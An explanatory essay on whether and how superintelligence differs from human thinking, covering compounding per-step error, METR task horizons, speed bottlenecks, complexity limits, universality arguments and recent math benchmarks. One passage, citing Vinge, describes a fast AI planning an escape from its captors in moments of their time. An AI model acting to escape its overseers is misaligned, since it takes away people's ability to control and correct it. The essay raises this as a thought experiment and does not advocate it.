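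Chemistry falls between chess and the bakery. How two molecules react depends on physics, not on the people in the laboratory, so a system could become superhuman at predicting reactions while remaining ignorant of persuasion and strategy. But many chemists also choose which drugs to develop, and that depends on patients, doctors, patents and what rival firms are likely to do. A developer who wants a narrow chemistry system is more likely to get one by training it on reactions than by having it run a drug company.

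## How do small differences in speed or error decide what can be done at all?

Running a drug company takes thousands of steps, from choosing a molecule to satisfying a regulator, and one serious mistake can waste all the earlier work. A system that makes slightly fewer mistakes than its rival may therefore succeed at such work where the rival almost always fails. Small differences in speed or memory can matter just as much, though some enormous ones have little effect.

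### A thousand steps in a row

Suppose a task consists of *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p* regardless of what happened before, and a single failure ruins the task. Then

chance of finishing = p^n

A system that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, while one that gets 99.9% right has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps. On a task of 1,000 steps, the 99% system finishes about once in 23,000 attempts, and the 99.9% system finishes 37% of the time. A test of 100 single steps would barely reveal the difference, since the 99% system would make one mistake on average and the 99.9% system would usually make none.

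Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find *H*, the number of steps that a system can finish with probability *s*:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

When errors are rare, halving the error rate doubles *H*. A system that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.5% accuracy the task can be about 138 steps long, and at 99.75% about 277. On a test of single steps, progress would seem to be slowing, because the second gain in accuracy is half the size of the first, but each gain doubles the length of task that the system can finish.

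To test whether language models behave like this, the researchers gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. This takes no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model in this experiment had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A model with constant accuracy would have to get about one turn in 22 wrong to do that badly.

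In fact its accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because the conversation got longer. To test another possible cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of a model's earlier answers so that it contained a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the record contained, the more the model made at turn 100. They call this *self-conditioning*. Language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and after a record full of mistakes, that may be another mistake. Larger models handled long records better, but not flawed ones. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not self-condition.

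The researchers also gave reasoning models many words at once and looked for the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, about five times as many as Claude 4 Sonnet, which came second with 432. If every step fails independently, GPT-5 makes one error in about 9,750 steps and Claude makes one in about 1,940, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points in accuracy per step (99.990% versus 99.948%) is enough to produce the fivefold difference in list length.

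The formula assumes that nobody repairs a mistake. A system that goes wrong on 1% of steps, but notices and corrects nine out of ten of those mistakes, does as well as one that gets 99.9% of steps right initially. Suppose instead that an inspector can tell after every 100 steps whether the work is sound, and the system repeats any block that fails. The 99% system gets through a block 37% of the time, so it needs about 2.7 attempts per block, or about 2,700 steps for the whole task. Inspections therefore make a nearly impossible task achievable in less than three times as many steps as flawless work would take.

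This works only if the steps can be repeated and the inspector is reliable. Many programs come with automatic tests that immediately show whether a change has broken something, but a drug company may not learn for years that it chose the wrong molecule.

### Why 27 minutes and not 93?

An *AI agent* here is a language model that can use software tools to carry out tasks. METR, an organization that measures what such agents can do, compares them by the length of the tasks they complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) measured a task's length by how long it takes people. An agent's *50% horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its *80% horizon* is the length at which it succeeds four times out of five.

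Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a simple relation between the two. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, supposed that an agent has a constant *hazard*, the chance that it fails during the next minute of the task if it has survived so far. (The minutes are minutes of human work.) An agent's chance of success then halves with each additional 50% horizon, just as a radioactive substance halves with each half-life. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This gives

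80% horizon = 50% horizon × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.32 × 50% horizon

By the same reasoning, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, fits much worse. METR estimated its 50% horizon at 289 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 93 minutes, but METR's estimate on the same set of tasks was 27. Ord's model predicts that Opus 4.5 would complete 94% of 27-minute tasks, but it completed about 80%.

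Both estimates have wide margins of error, but other agents deviate in the same direction. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but a constant hazard would make them only about three times shorter. In February 2026, after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, Ord concluded that agents probably do not have a constant hazard after all. They do worse than his model predicts on tasks shorter than their 50% horizon and better on longer ones, as if the hazard fell as the task went on.

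An agent that gets past the initial difficulties may understand the task well enough to fix whatever goes wrong later. Kwa and colleagues found some direct evidence that agents have improved at this when they read the transcripts of failed runs. Newer agents adapted to their mistakes more often, while an older one tended to repeat actions that did not work.

But the gap between the horizons could also appear if agents never recovered from mistakes, because tasks of the same length are not equally hard. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours. The agent's hazard is constant within each task, yet its 50% horizon across all the tasks is about three hours and its 80% horizon is only 40 minutes. With the same 50% horizon, a single constant hazard for all tasks would give an 80% horizon of 58 minutes. Most failures on short tasks come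 from the hard half. On tasks several hours long, the agent fails nearly all the hard ones, so the success rate depends mainly on the easy ones and falls more slowly as tasks get longer.

Ord pointed out this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) makes it precise. A mixture of tasks with constant hazards could have produced the whole of the kind of curve METR fits if the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less. For Opus 4.5, that ratio is less than a tenth. The same curve could also come from hazards that fall, or even rise, during each task.

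Running each task twice helps test whether the hazard is constant. If it is, two runs of a one-hour task are as risky as one run of an equally difficult two-hour task, because both involve two hours of exposure. The share of one-hour tasks on which both runs succeed should then equal the share of two-hour tasks on which a single run succeeds. In the example with two kinds of task, both shares are 58%. If the first share is larger than the second, doubling the length of a task must more than double the risk.

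Ruiqi Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence that hazards fall. For the five most capable agents in METR's older data, the evidence favoured hazards that rise. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and it disappeared when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people. The test also assumes that long tasks differ from short ones only in length. If tasks that take people twice as long tend to be more than twice as hard for an agent, the hazard will seem to rise even if it doesn't. Zhao's paper is a preprint, and AI assistants did much of its mathematics and programming, so it needs independent checking.

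Tasks made of similar steps should avoid much of this ambiguity. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports 10,664 runs on tasks of adjustable length. A constant chance of failure per step fit the results best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others there was a threshold, and strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length before their success rate fell sharply. Tests on shorter tasks alone would not have predicted this drop.

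The 27-minute horizon is therefore weak evidence about whether Opus 4.5 recovers from errors, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use the model. A firm that needs four successes in five could rely on it for half an hour's work, although its 50% horizon was nearly five hours. According to Kwa and colleagues, both horizons were doubling about every 205 days. If 80% horizons stay four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, agents will reach any given task length at 80% reliability about 14 to 18 months after they first reach it at 50%.

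### Answers that come too late

A perfect forecast of tomorrow's weather is useless if it takes a week to compute, an example from the computer scientists Richard Lipton and Kenneth Regan that Gwern Branwen quotes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Suppose a computer needs 30 hours to forecast the weather 24 hours ahead, so the forecast arrives too late to use. Doubling the computer's speed cuts the time to 15 hours and makes the forecast useful, because people now get nine hours' warning. Doubling the speed again improves an already useful forecast by extending the warning to 16.5 hours.

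Speed helps less when part of the work consists of waiting. If *w* is the share of the original time spent waiting, and *s* is how many times faster the rest becomes, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w) / s)

Programmers know this as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Suppose opening a bakery takes 80 days of planning and then 20 days of waiting for the council's permission, so that *w*, the share of the time spent waiting, is 0.2.

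| How much faster the planning becomes | Total time | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| No faster | 100 days | 1 |
| 2 times | 60 days | 1.7 times |
| 10 times | 28 days | 3.6 times |
| 100 times | 20.8 days | 4.8 times |
| 1,000,000 times | Just over 20 days | Almost 5 times |

The whole project can't go more than five times faster, however fast the planning becomes. This limit applies even to what Bostrom calls a speed superintelligence, which thinks like a person but much faster. A tenfold speed-up in planning is enough to get the shop if the landlord wants a decision within 30 days, but even a millionfold speed-up can't meet a two-week deadline.

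The waiting time depends partly on the plan, though. Someone who applied for permission on the first day, and planned the ovens and staff while waiting, would need only a fourfold speed-up to finish in 20 days. Someone who applied for ten sites at once would be less likely to have to start again after a refusal. So a bottleneck is less of a limit for a system that finds a better way to organize the work than for one that does the same work faster. But some waits remain, such as the forester's wait for the trees to grow.

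### Four variables at once

People have trouble thinking about more than a few related things at once. *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (Halford et al., 2005) measured this limit by asking people to interpret graphs of *interactions*, in which the effect of one variable depends on others. Rain and school terms would have a two-way interaction if rain delayed a bus by ten minutes during term and by two minutes in the holidays. The interaction would be three-way if this pattern held on weekdays but not at weekends.

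Halford's team used interactions because people can't easily split them into smaller problems. For example, the effect of rain on the bus depends on both the school term and the day of the week. People were markedly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and with five variables they did no better than guessing. The researchers concluded that people can process at most about four related variables together.

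Practical reasoning seems to have a similar limit. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites psychologist Gary Klein's finding that people's mental simulations rarely involve more than about three causes and six steps. Klein described a professor who predicted fairly well how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism, using only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. The professor's main mistake was believing the government's promise that it would be ruthless about closing unproductive factories. Less sophisticated experts named two of the three variables and did not simulate anything. Sotala points out that computer models can include thousands of variables.

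People often get round the limit by treating several variables as one, as a driver does when thinking about speed without separately considering distance and time. They can also use a pencil to work through the 32 combinations of five yes-or-no variables one at a time and find the pattern that they could not see in a graph. With 20 such variables there are more than a million combinations, which at one a minute would take about two years of nonstop work. So people can often make up for limited memory by taking more time, and whether they can solve the problem then depends on the deadline.

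A little more memory can also determine whether a problem can be solved. Suppose a listener hears many four-note tunes in which each note is either high or low. The first three notes are random, and the fourth always copies the first. A listener who can remember only the last two notes will guess the fourth correctly half the time, while one who can remember three will soon be right every time. More practice or faster thinking would not help the listener with the shorter memory, who has forgotten the first note by the time it has to guess the fourth.

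Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi (2024) apply this kind of reasoning to evolution in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*. They argue that human thought came to differ in kind from animal thought through a quantitative change. Human brains can process more information overall and share it more widely between memory, attention and learning, which lets people learn rules that other animals can't represent. Many psychologists instead explain human uniqueness by special mental equipment, such as equipment for language or for understanding other minds.

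Cantlon and Piantadosi's article interprets existing research, and people who think human intelligence depends on special mental equipment can interpret much of that research differently. The theory also requires a measure of capacity other than brain size. Gwern's essay gives elephants about 267 billion neurons and humans 86 billion, and suggests that elephants need many of theirs to run such a large body. But if Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, in at least one case more capacity of the same kind produced abilities that a creature with less could not have gained through any amount of effort.

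### When problems outgrow the computer

How much a faster computer helps depends on how quickly the computation a problem needs grows with the problem's size. Suppose a computer can solve problems up to size 100 in the time available, and its owner replaces it with one a thousand times faster.

| How cost grows with size *n* | Largest problem before | Largest problem after |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to *n* | 100 | 100,000 |
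| As *n*² | 100 | About 3,200 |
| As *n*³ | 100 | 1,000 |
| As 2^*n*, doubling with each unit | 100 | 110 |

If the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows as the square of its size, a computer a thousand times faster can handle problems about 32 times larger in the same time. If the number of steps doubles with each added unit of size, each thousandfold speedup adds only about ten units, because two to the power of ten is about a thousand.

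Predicting a chaotic system, such as the weather, has a similar difficulty, because tiny errors in the initial measurements grow until they make the forecast useless. If the errors double every two days, measurements ten times more accurate extend the useful forecast by log₂(10) × 2 days, or about 6.6 days, and measurements a million times more accurate extend it by about 40 days. No amount of thinking can make up for the missing measurements, since two skies that produce the same reading on every instrument may still develop differently.

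The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence concludes that there is probably a limit to how intelligent anything can be. In a passage quoted in a 2016 draft of Sotala's survey, he compares intelligence to precision in engineering, which can improve but never become infinite. He argues that good decisions depend on predictions, and that beyond a certain point in the future, uncertainty dominates and "further computational power doesn't help you".

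If so, a superintelligence might be only slightly better than people at the things that matter most. Gwern's essay recounts a related argument about Good's intelligence explosion by the writer and technologist Ramez Naam. Naam supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, measured by its ability to do AI research. By his calculation, a machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a machine only 70% as intelligent as itself.

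This figure doesn't seem to follow from his assumption. If a team with an ability of 1 can design a machine with an ability of 2, that machine can do twice as much work in the same time, so it can complete a design that is twice as difficult. Under the square rule, the new design has an ability of 2 × √2, or about 2.8. The next machines would reach about 3.4 and 3.7, and later ones would approach 4 without passing it. Gwern makes a simpler objection, that a machine could always produce one as intelligent as itself by copying itself.

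Naam is still right that the process levels off under this rule, but it does so at four times the ability of the human team, and doubling the available computing power would raise the ceiling to eight times. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows how the difficulty grows. Still, the example shows that diminishing returns can stop an explosion without keeping machines anywhere near the human level. Gwern argues that Good's and Vinge's arguments don't require improvement to continue forever, only to end well above human ability.

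### Do these limits cap the value of intelligence?

Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but replies that people may be nowhere near them. He cites a forecasting tournament that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped run, on questions such as whether Greece would leave the European Union. The best participants, called "superforecasters", were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other participants were about events 100 days away. They had the same news as everyone else and often spent only a few hours a day on it. So the others' mistakes at 100 days can't have happened mainly because the world is unpredictable.

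For some questions, though, forecasters may already be close to the limit of what can be predicted. In an earlier study of long-range political forecasts, Tetlock found that experts did no better than well-informed newspaper readers. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein attributed this to the difficulty of the subject rather than to the experts. They argued that no one could have predicted the history of the twentieth century, because it depended so much on whether the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao were male. No forecaster in 1870, however intelligent, could have known that. A superintelligence would presumably have been better at recognizing which questions were unanswerable, which is useful.

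Gwern disputes almost every step of the argument from computational difficulty. Theorems about difficulty usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and people seldom need either. Finding the shortest route through a long list of cities is hard, and the computation required by known exact methods can grow exponentially with the number of cities. Yet by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible, which would be close enough for a delivery company. People can also replace a hard problem with an easier one. A warehouse robot that is poor at recognizing its surroundings can follow lines painted on the floor, and a farmer who can't predict a drought can install irrigation.

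Gwern's most important reply is that a small advantage can have large consequences in competition. In 2016 the best chess program was rated about 3,358, while Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was 2,882. Under the usual rating formula, the program's expected score against him is 94% of the points. Gwern treats this as a 94% chance of winning each game, ignoring draws, and calculates that the program would win 99.8% of five-game matches.

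A much smaller gap can also be decisive if the contest is long enough. A player who wins 55% of games, with no draws, wins a five-game match 59% of the time, a 101-game match about 84% of the time, and a 1,001-game match more than 99.9% of the time.

Some contests magnify an advantage even more quickly, because the winner takes everything. If two companies are racing to patent the same drug, the one that files a day earlier may get the whole market. A trader who reacts a millisecond sooner can take a bargain before anyone else. On an exponentially hard problem, a thousandfold speed-up might let a system handle ten more units. If its rivals can handle 100 units and the prize goes to whoever solves 105, the system might gain a great deal from those ten.

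This answers the claim that small improvements must have small consequences, but not Lawrence's claim that some things are unpredictable. If nobody can forecast next year's storms, nobody can gain an advantage by forecasting them slightly better. Competition also matters less when the aim is to solve a problem rather than beat a rival. Patients with a disease need a cure that works, and a system that is slightly better than its rivals but still can't find one doesn't help them. The two arguments conflict only if one assumes that intelligence has the same value for both aims.

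### When a difference of degree becomes one of kind

If one system gets 99% of steps right and another gets 99.9%, how much that difference matters depends on the length of the task.

| Steps in the task | Chance of finishing at 99% per step | Chance of finishing at 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |
| 100,000 | Effectively zero | Effectively zero |

Both systems are useful on tasks of ten steps, though one is better, and neither has a realistic chance on tasks of 100,000 steps. The better system can do something the other can't only on tasks of intermediate length. A difference of degree becomes one of kind when success requires passing a threshold that lies between the two systems and the weaker one has no practical way around it.

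The 99% system can do a 1,000-step task if an inspector checks its work every 100 steps, though more slowly and at greater expense. It can't do the task at all if a mistake is irreversible or stays hidden until the end. Similarly, writing things down may make up for a small memory when there is plenty of time, but not in an emergency.

A superhuman system's small lead on each step can therefore become overwhelming over a whole project. Someone who found the system almost equal to people on short questions might conclude, after watching both attempt a project of a thousand steps, that it had an ability people lack altogether. People could close much of that gap by checking one another's work, which is one of the main things organizations do.

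## Is there a kind of thinking that more time could not supply?

Organizations get more done than individuals partly because many people can work at once. Bostrom counts this as one of three ways an intelligence could be "super". *Superintelligence 5*, the online reading group's notes on a chapter of his 2014 book, summarizes all three. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects, and improves when more join or when someone organizes them better. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, though it needn't be faster at the tasks they can do.

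The notes compare this to a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. Which improvement helps most depends on the job. Someone who thinks ten times faster will find a fact on the internet about ten times sooner, but ten ordinary people searching separately will find it only a little sooner than one. Bostrom therefore says the three forms differ in *direct reach*, the tasks each can do itself, but have the same *indirect reach*, because each could eventually produce the others.

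Quality is the hardest of the three forms to define. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* describes a system that is at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent", which is nearly circular. Bostrom relies on comparisons, such as the one between people and other animals. In 2014, the reading group discussed whether quality is a separate form at all. People can carry out any computation by hand, very slowly, so a quality superintelligence might differ from a person with a pencil only in speed.

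### A person with enough paper

The puzzle relies on Turing's work from 1936. A *Turing machine* is an imaginary device that reads one symbol at a time from a paper tape, looks up what to write and which way to move in a table of rules, and repeats. Turing showed that a single *universal* machine can imitate all the others if someone writes their rules on its tape. The argument from universality goes like this:

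1. A person can do everything a universal Turing machine does, because each step only requires reading a symbol, consulting a table and writing.
2. With unlimited time and paper, a person can therefore carry out any computation that a computer can.
3. A superintelligence reaches its answers by computation, if it is a computer or a brain that a computer could simulate.
4. A person could therefore reach the same answers eventually, so the two differ only in speed and memory.

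Hassabis relied on the same idea when he told LeCun that brains could in principle learn anything computable.

One participant in the reading group objected that people are too inaccurate to imitate a Turing machine. Another replied that a person who gets 5% of steps wrong could repeat each step. If each step has two possible results and mistakes are independent, someone who does every step 21 times and keeps the more common result will be wrong about once in a billion steps. The work takes 21 times as long, but time is unlimited in this argument.

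David Deutsch, a physicist and a founder of quantum computing, extends the argument from computation to explanation. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had speculated that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, a LessWrong discussion, quotes Deutsch's reply from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch argues that if our brains lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If our brains lack something that no amount of computing could supply, then the world cannot be explained, and he says believing that is like believing in the supernatural.

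The second half of this reply is weaker than the first. Quantum theory explains a great deal even though no chimpanzee can understand it. Likewise, the world could be explicable to some minds but not to ours without being supernatural.

Deutsch gave a further argument when Patel interviewed him in *David Deutsch*. Suppose aliens have a special brain part for some concept we lack. Like the rest of a brain, that part can only send signals and alter chemicals. An artificial device could compute the same signals, and surgeons could connect it to a human brain. Deutsch concludes that the only hardware limits are speed and memory, and that people can add more of both.

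### Doing the steps without understanding them

Suppose someone who has never heard of chess carries out Stockfish's program by hand. At one position a minute, they would need about two years to examine a million positions, which the engine does in under a second. They would eventually write down the same superb move as Stockfish, but they couldn't say why it was good, or even that it was a move in a game.

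The philosopher John Searle made a similar point with his *Chinese room* thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers written questions in Chinese by following instructions. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. A common reply is that although the person doesn't understand Chinese, the whole system of person, instructions and paper does.

Searle's view and the reply to it both count against the universality argument, because on either view the person in the room hasn't understood the superintelligence's thoughts. Searle holds that nothing in the room understands, so imitating a superintelligence by hand wouldn't reproduce its understanding. The reply holds that the whole system understands, in which case the room would contain a very slow superintelligence, and the person inside would be doing the job of a processor chip.

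A participant in the LessWrong discussion imagined teaching a kindergartner the symbol manipulations that all computers rely on. The child could perform every operation in an advanced calculation but would have no idea what the calculation was for. If the child forgot a rule, they couldn't work it out again and might not even notice it was missing.

Deutsch's view that people are *universal explainers*, able to explain anything that can be explained, is a conjecture separate from the universality of computation. He doesn't claim that computing something amounts to understanding it. He thinks that the ability to explain, and perhaps consciousness too, arrived in humans in a single jump. Turing proved that one machine can imitate all the others, but nobody has a comparable proof about explaining. Evidence is also hard to collect, because people can't list the ideas they are unable to have.

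Deutsch's own view of apes also makes the conjecture harder to support. He told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone made intricate changes to its neurons, because people don't use most of their memory at any one time. If so, apes fail to understand quantum theory mainly because of their software. In that case, the power of our hardware doesn't tell us whether some other program could understand things that human software can't.

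### Who finds the program?

Someone imitating a superintelligence by hand would need its program. One participant in the reading group imagined giving a monkey an impossibly fast universal computer. The monkey would know it wanted bananas, but not how to use the computer to get them. A person would do better, but would still have to work out which program designs a vaccine or ends a war.

More time can sometimes replace insight here too. Someone who wants to prove a theorem can write out every possible text in order of length and check whether each is a valid proof. If a proof exists, this method will find it. But 50 symbols can form about 10^170 texts of 100 characters, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

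The method also requires a way to recognize the right answer. Anyone who knows the rules of logic can check a proof by reading it, but nobody can tell from the text of a peace treaty alone whether the two sides will keep to it. A person who wrote out every possible treaty would eventually write the best one, but wouldn't know which it was.

### A dog's mind at very high speed

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, a version of his essay predicting "superhuman intelligence", made a distinction much like Bostrom's. He called a mind that only thinks faster than people "weak superhumanity". Even such a mind would be hard to confine. If its captors thought a million times more slowly, it could spend ten years planning an escape in about five minutes of their time.

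Vinge used "strong superhumanity" to mean more than a faster version of a human-equivalent mind. He found it hard to describe, so he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain a single human insight from a thousand years of "doggy living". That seems very unlikely, because the dog would spend that time thinking about food, smells and other dogs, and would get no closer to understanding algebra.

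According to the universality argument, a person with enough time and paper could work through the program of any machine, however intelligent. A dog can't follow written rules, so no amount of time would let it work through even a calculator's program. Dogs are a poor analogy for people in this respect, because people have crossed a threshold that dogs have not, and there is no similar threshold above us for what a mind can compute.

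The analogy still holds for what a mind can understand or discover for itself. A person who carried out a superintelligence's program by hand would be like the chess novice who carried out Stockfish's. A very fast person without that program might think for a thousand years without having the ideas it contains, just as the dog would never think of algebra.

Vinge also doubted that a human mind could make good use of unlimited time. He thought that a mind whose capacity never grew would, after a few thousand years, resemble a repeating tape loop more than a person. A machine with ten bits of memory that follows fixed rules and receives no input must end up in an exact loop. It has only 1,024 possible states, so it must return to an earlier one within 1,024 steps and repeat the same sequence from then on. A brain has too many possible states to run out of them in any realistic time, but the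 example shows why the universality argument depends on unlimited paper as well as unlimited time.

### When everything speeds up together

Greater speed may not make a mind more intelligent. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considers a simulated world whose inhabitants are also simulated. Suppose the world is a village and its owners start running it a thousand times faster. The villagers think a thousand times faster, but rain falls and bread bakes a thousand times faster too, so they notice no difference. A research project that would have taken them thirty years still takes thirty years by their calendar, although someone outside sees the speedup and gets the results in eleven days.

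If the villagers could look out, they would see the outside world slow down. The people there would seem slower but, as Hutter puts it, "not dumber". He concludes that an explosion in speed need not be an explosion in intelligence.

Speeding up a mind but not the world around it does make a difference. A doctor who thought a thousand times faster than her colleagues would have far more time to consider each test result, so she would make better decisions in the same amount of hospital time. But each result would seem to her to take a thousand times longer to arrive, so she would have less information per hour of thought. Speeding up only the world would give a mind more information for each decision but less time to think about it.

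A speed advantage is always relative to the pace of something else, such as a patient's illness or a rival's next move. Hutter asks whether the faster of two programs that always give the same answers is more intelligent, and he finds no clear boundary between speed and intelligence. Still, he thinks people are more intelligent than dogs and not just faster, though nobody can say exactly why.

### A proof that nobody could read

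One critic of the word "superintelligence" thinks machines will never have a superior *kind* of intelligence and suggests calling them "super-equipped" instead, like a crane that lifts more than a person can but does the same kind of work. According to this critic, an expert can explain anything to a motivated learner who has enough time. So if nobody could ever explain a machine's answer to people, even with enough time and background, the answer would not come from superior intelligence and might just be noise.

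A real proof is a good test of this claim. Three whole numbers form a *Pythagorean triple* if the squares of the two smaller ones add up to the square of the largest, as with 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for determining whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

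There are 2^7,825 ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825 red or blue, far too many to check separately. The researchers' program divided the problem into a million cases and looked for a contradiction in each. If 3 and 4 are red, for example, then 5 must be blue, and if 12 is also blue, then 13 must be red. A case is impossible if such steps force a number to be both colours. The search took about two days on 800 processor cores, and the proof is almost 200 terabytes long, or roughly 200 trillion characters. At 20 characters a second, reading it would take about 317,000 years.

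A small part of the proof is easy to explain. Suppose 2,520 is red. If it is blue, the two colours can be swapped. Then in every valid colouring of the numbers up to 7,824, both 5,180 and 5,865 are red, while 625 and 7,800 are blue. Each of these pairs forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can be neither red nor blue. But no one has a short explanation of why those four numbers must have those colours. Heule and colleagues leave open whether there is a proof that people could read.

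If the learner has unlimited time, this proof passes the critic's test, since someone could explain it one step at a time. But every computation that a superintelligence could finish would also pass, because all computations consist of simple steps, so the test would not rule out any superintelligence that runs on a computer. A reader who spent 317,000 years checking the steps might still not see why the theorem is true.

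The proof fails the test if the learner has only one lifetime. But it is not noise, because it establishes a theorem, and the researchers' computers checked all of it in about 16,000 processor-hours.

The critic could reply that the program that produced the proof wasn't intelligent. That may be right, and Heule and colleagues say that, from a human point of view, such proofs are "a giant heap of random information". But the critic's claim was that answers nobody can explain are not superior solutions, and this one solved a problem that mathematicians had not. People can also use an answer without understanding it. A patient can benefit from a drug even if no one can explain how the machine that designed it arrived at the molecule.

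A mind that found a one-page proof of the same theorem would have discovered something the long proof doesn't contain. The one-page proof is a better example of what people mean by quality than the long one, even though it would be much easier to explain.

### Possible in principle, impossible in a lifetime

Someone who did one step of a computation every second, without sleeping, for 80 years would complete about 2.5 billion steps. An ordinary laptop can do that many in about a second. The universality argument and the reading group's notes can both be right, because the argument concerns what this person could do with unlimited time, while the notes describe quality superintelligence as doing what people can't do *in practice*. Deutsch himself accepts that people could not solve some route-planning problems within the age of the universe.

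Calling a mind with better methods "merely faster" is misleading, even in principle. For example, a program that sorts a list by comparing every item with every other takes about *n*² steps for *n* items, while a better program takes about *n* × log₂(*n*).

| Items in the list | Steps with the worse method | Steps with the better method | How much faster a computer the worse method needs to keep up |
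|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 times |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000 times |
| 1 billion | 1 billion billion | 30 billion | 33 million times |

On a long enough list, a computer running a better method will beat one running a worse method, however much faster the second computer is. A faster computer shortens every task in the same proportion, but a better method can make a hopeless task quick while hardly affecting others. Anyone who says that a quality superintelligence is only a faster human therefore has to say how much faster, and the answer may differ for every problem.

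One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that finite memory limits which theories a person can entertain, so a limit on quantity is in effect also a limit on quality. Another replied that people can create more memory whenever they need it. Paper is a good substitute for memory when someone is adding a long column of figures, but it helps less if understanding an idea requires holding many parts of it in mind at once, which people do badly.

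Deutsch would answer that people can also improve their brains. Patel doubted that this would be easy. A participant in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* accepted that someone whose brain gradually gained new parts that worked as smoothly as the old ones might come to understand anything. But that person might be unable to explain this new understanding to their earlier self, just as an adult can't explain semiconductor physics to a kindergartner.

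If this is right, Deutsch has given a reason to think that people could keep up with superintelligent machines by changing themselves, but not that such machines are impossible. People who hadn't changed themselves would still have to decide whether to trust a machine whose reasoning they couldn't follow in the time available.

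## Do today's AI systems meet any of these definitions?

In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 proofs by one of its AI systems (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). Many are in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so mathematicians can be confident that a theorem is true before anyone understands why. Whether such a system is superintelligent depends on the definition and on what else the system can do.

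The strongest general-purpose systems of late 2026 include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Fable 5.2 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with a score of 65. The index ranks models against one another, so leading it doesn't show that a model is better than a person. Much of the more detailed evidence is about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, about eleven weeks before GPT-6.2 Astra.

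### Mathematics with and without known answers

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems written by professional mathematicians. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* says the problems can take experts weeks and reports a record score of 13%, by GPT-5 Pro. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98%.

OpenAI paid for the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* says the company had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems then in use. This is a reason for suspicion, but little suggests that it explains the scores. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of the others. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also reached 88% on a later version of Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

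Astra's 98% score includes no comparison with people. Each problem's author presumably knows its answer, so the authors together would get full marks. A single mathematician would probably do much worse, because few can do research in many branches of mathematics. Astra may therefore be better than any individual across the whole set without being better than the best specialist on each problem.

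For a harder test, the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős had posed or studied and that were still unsolved in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that five models each made one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

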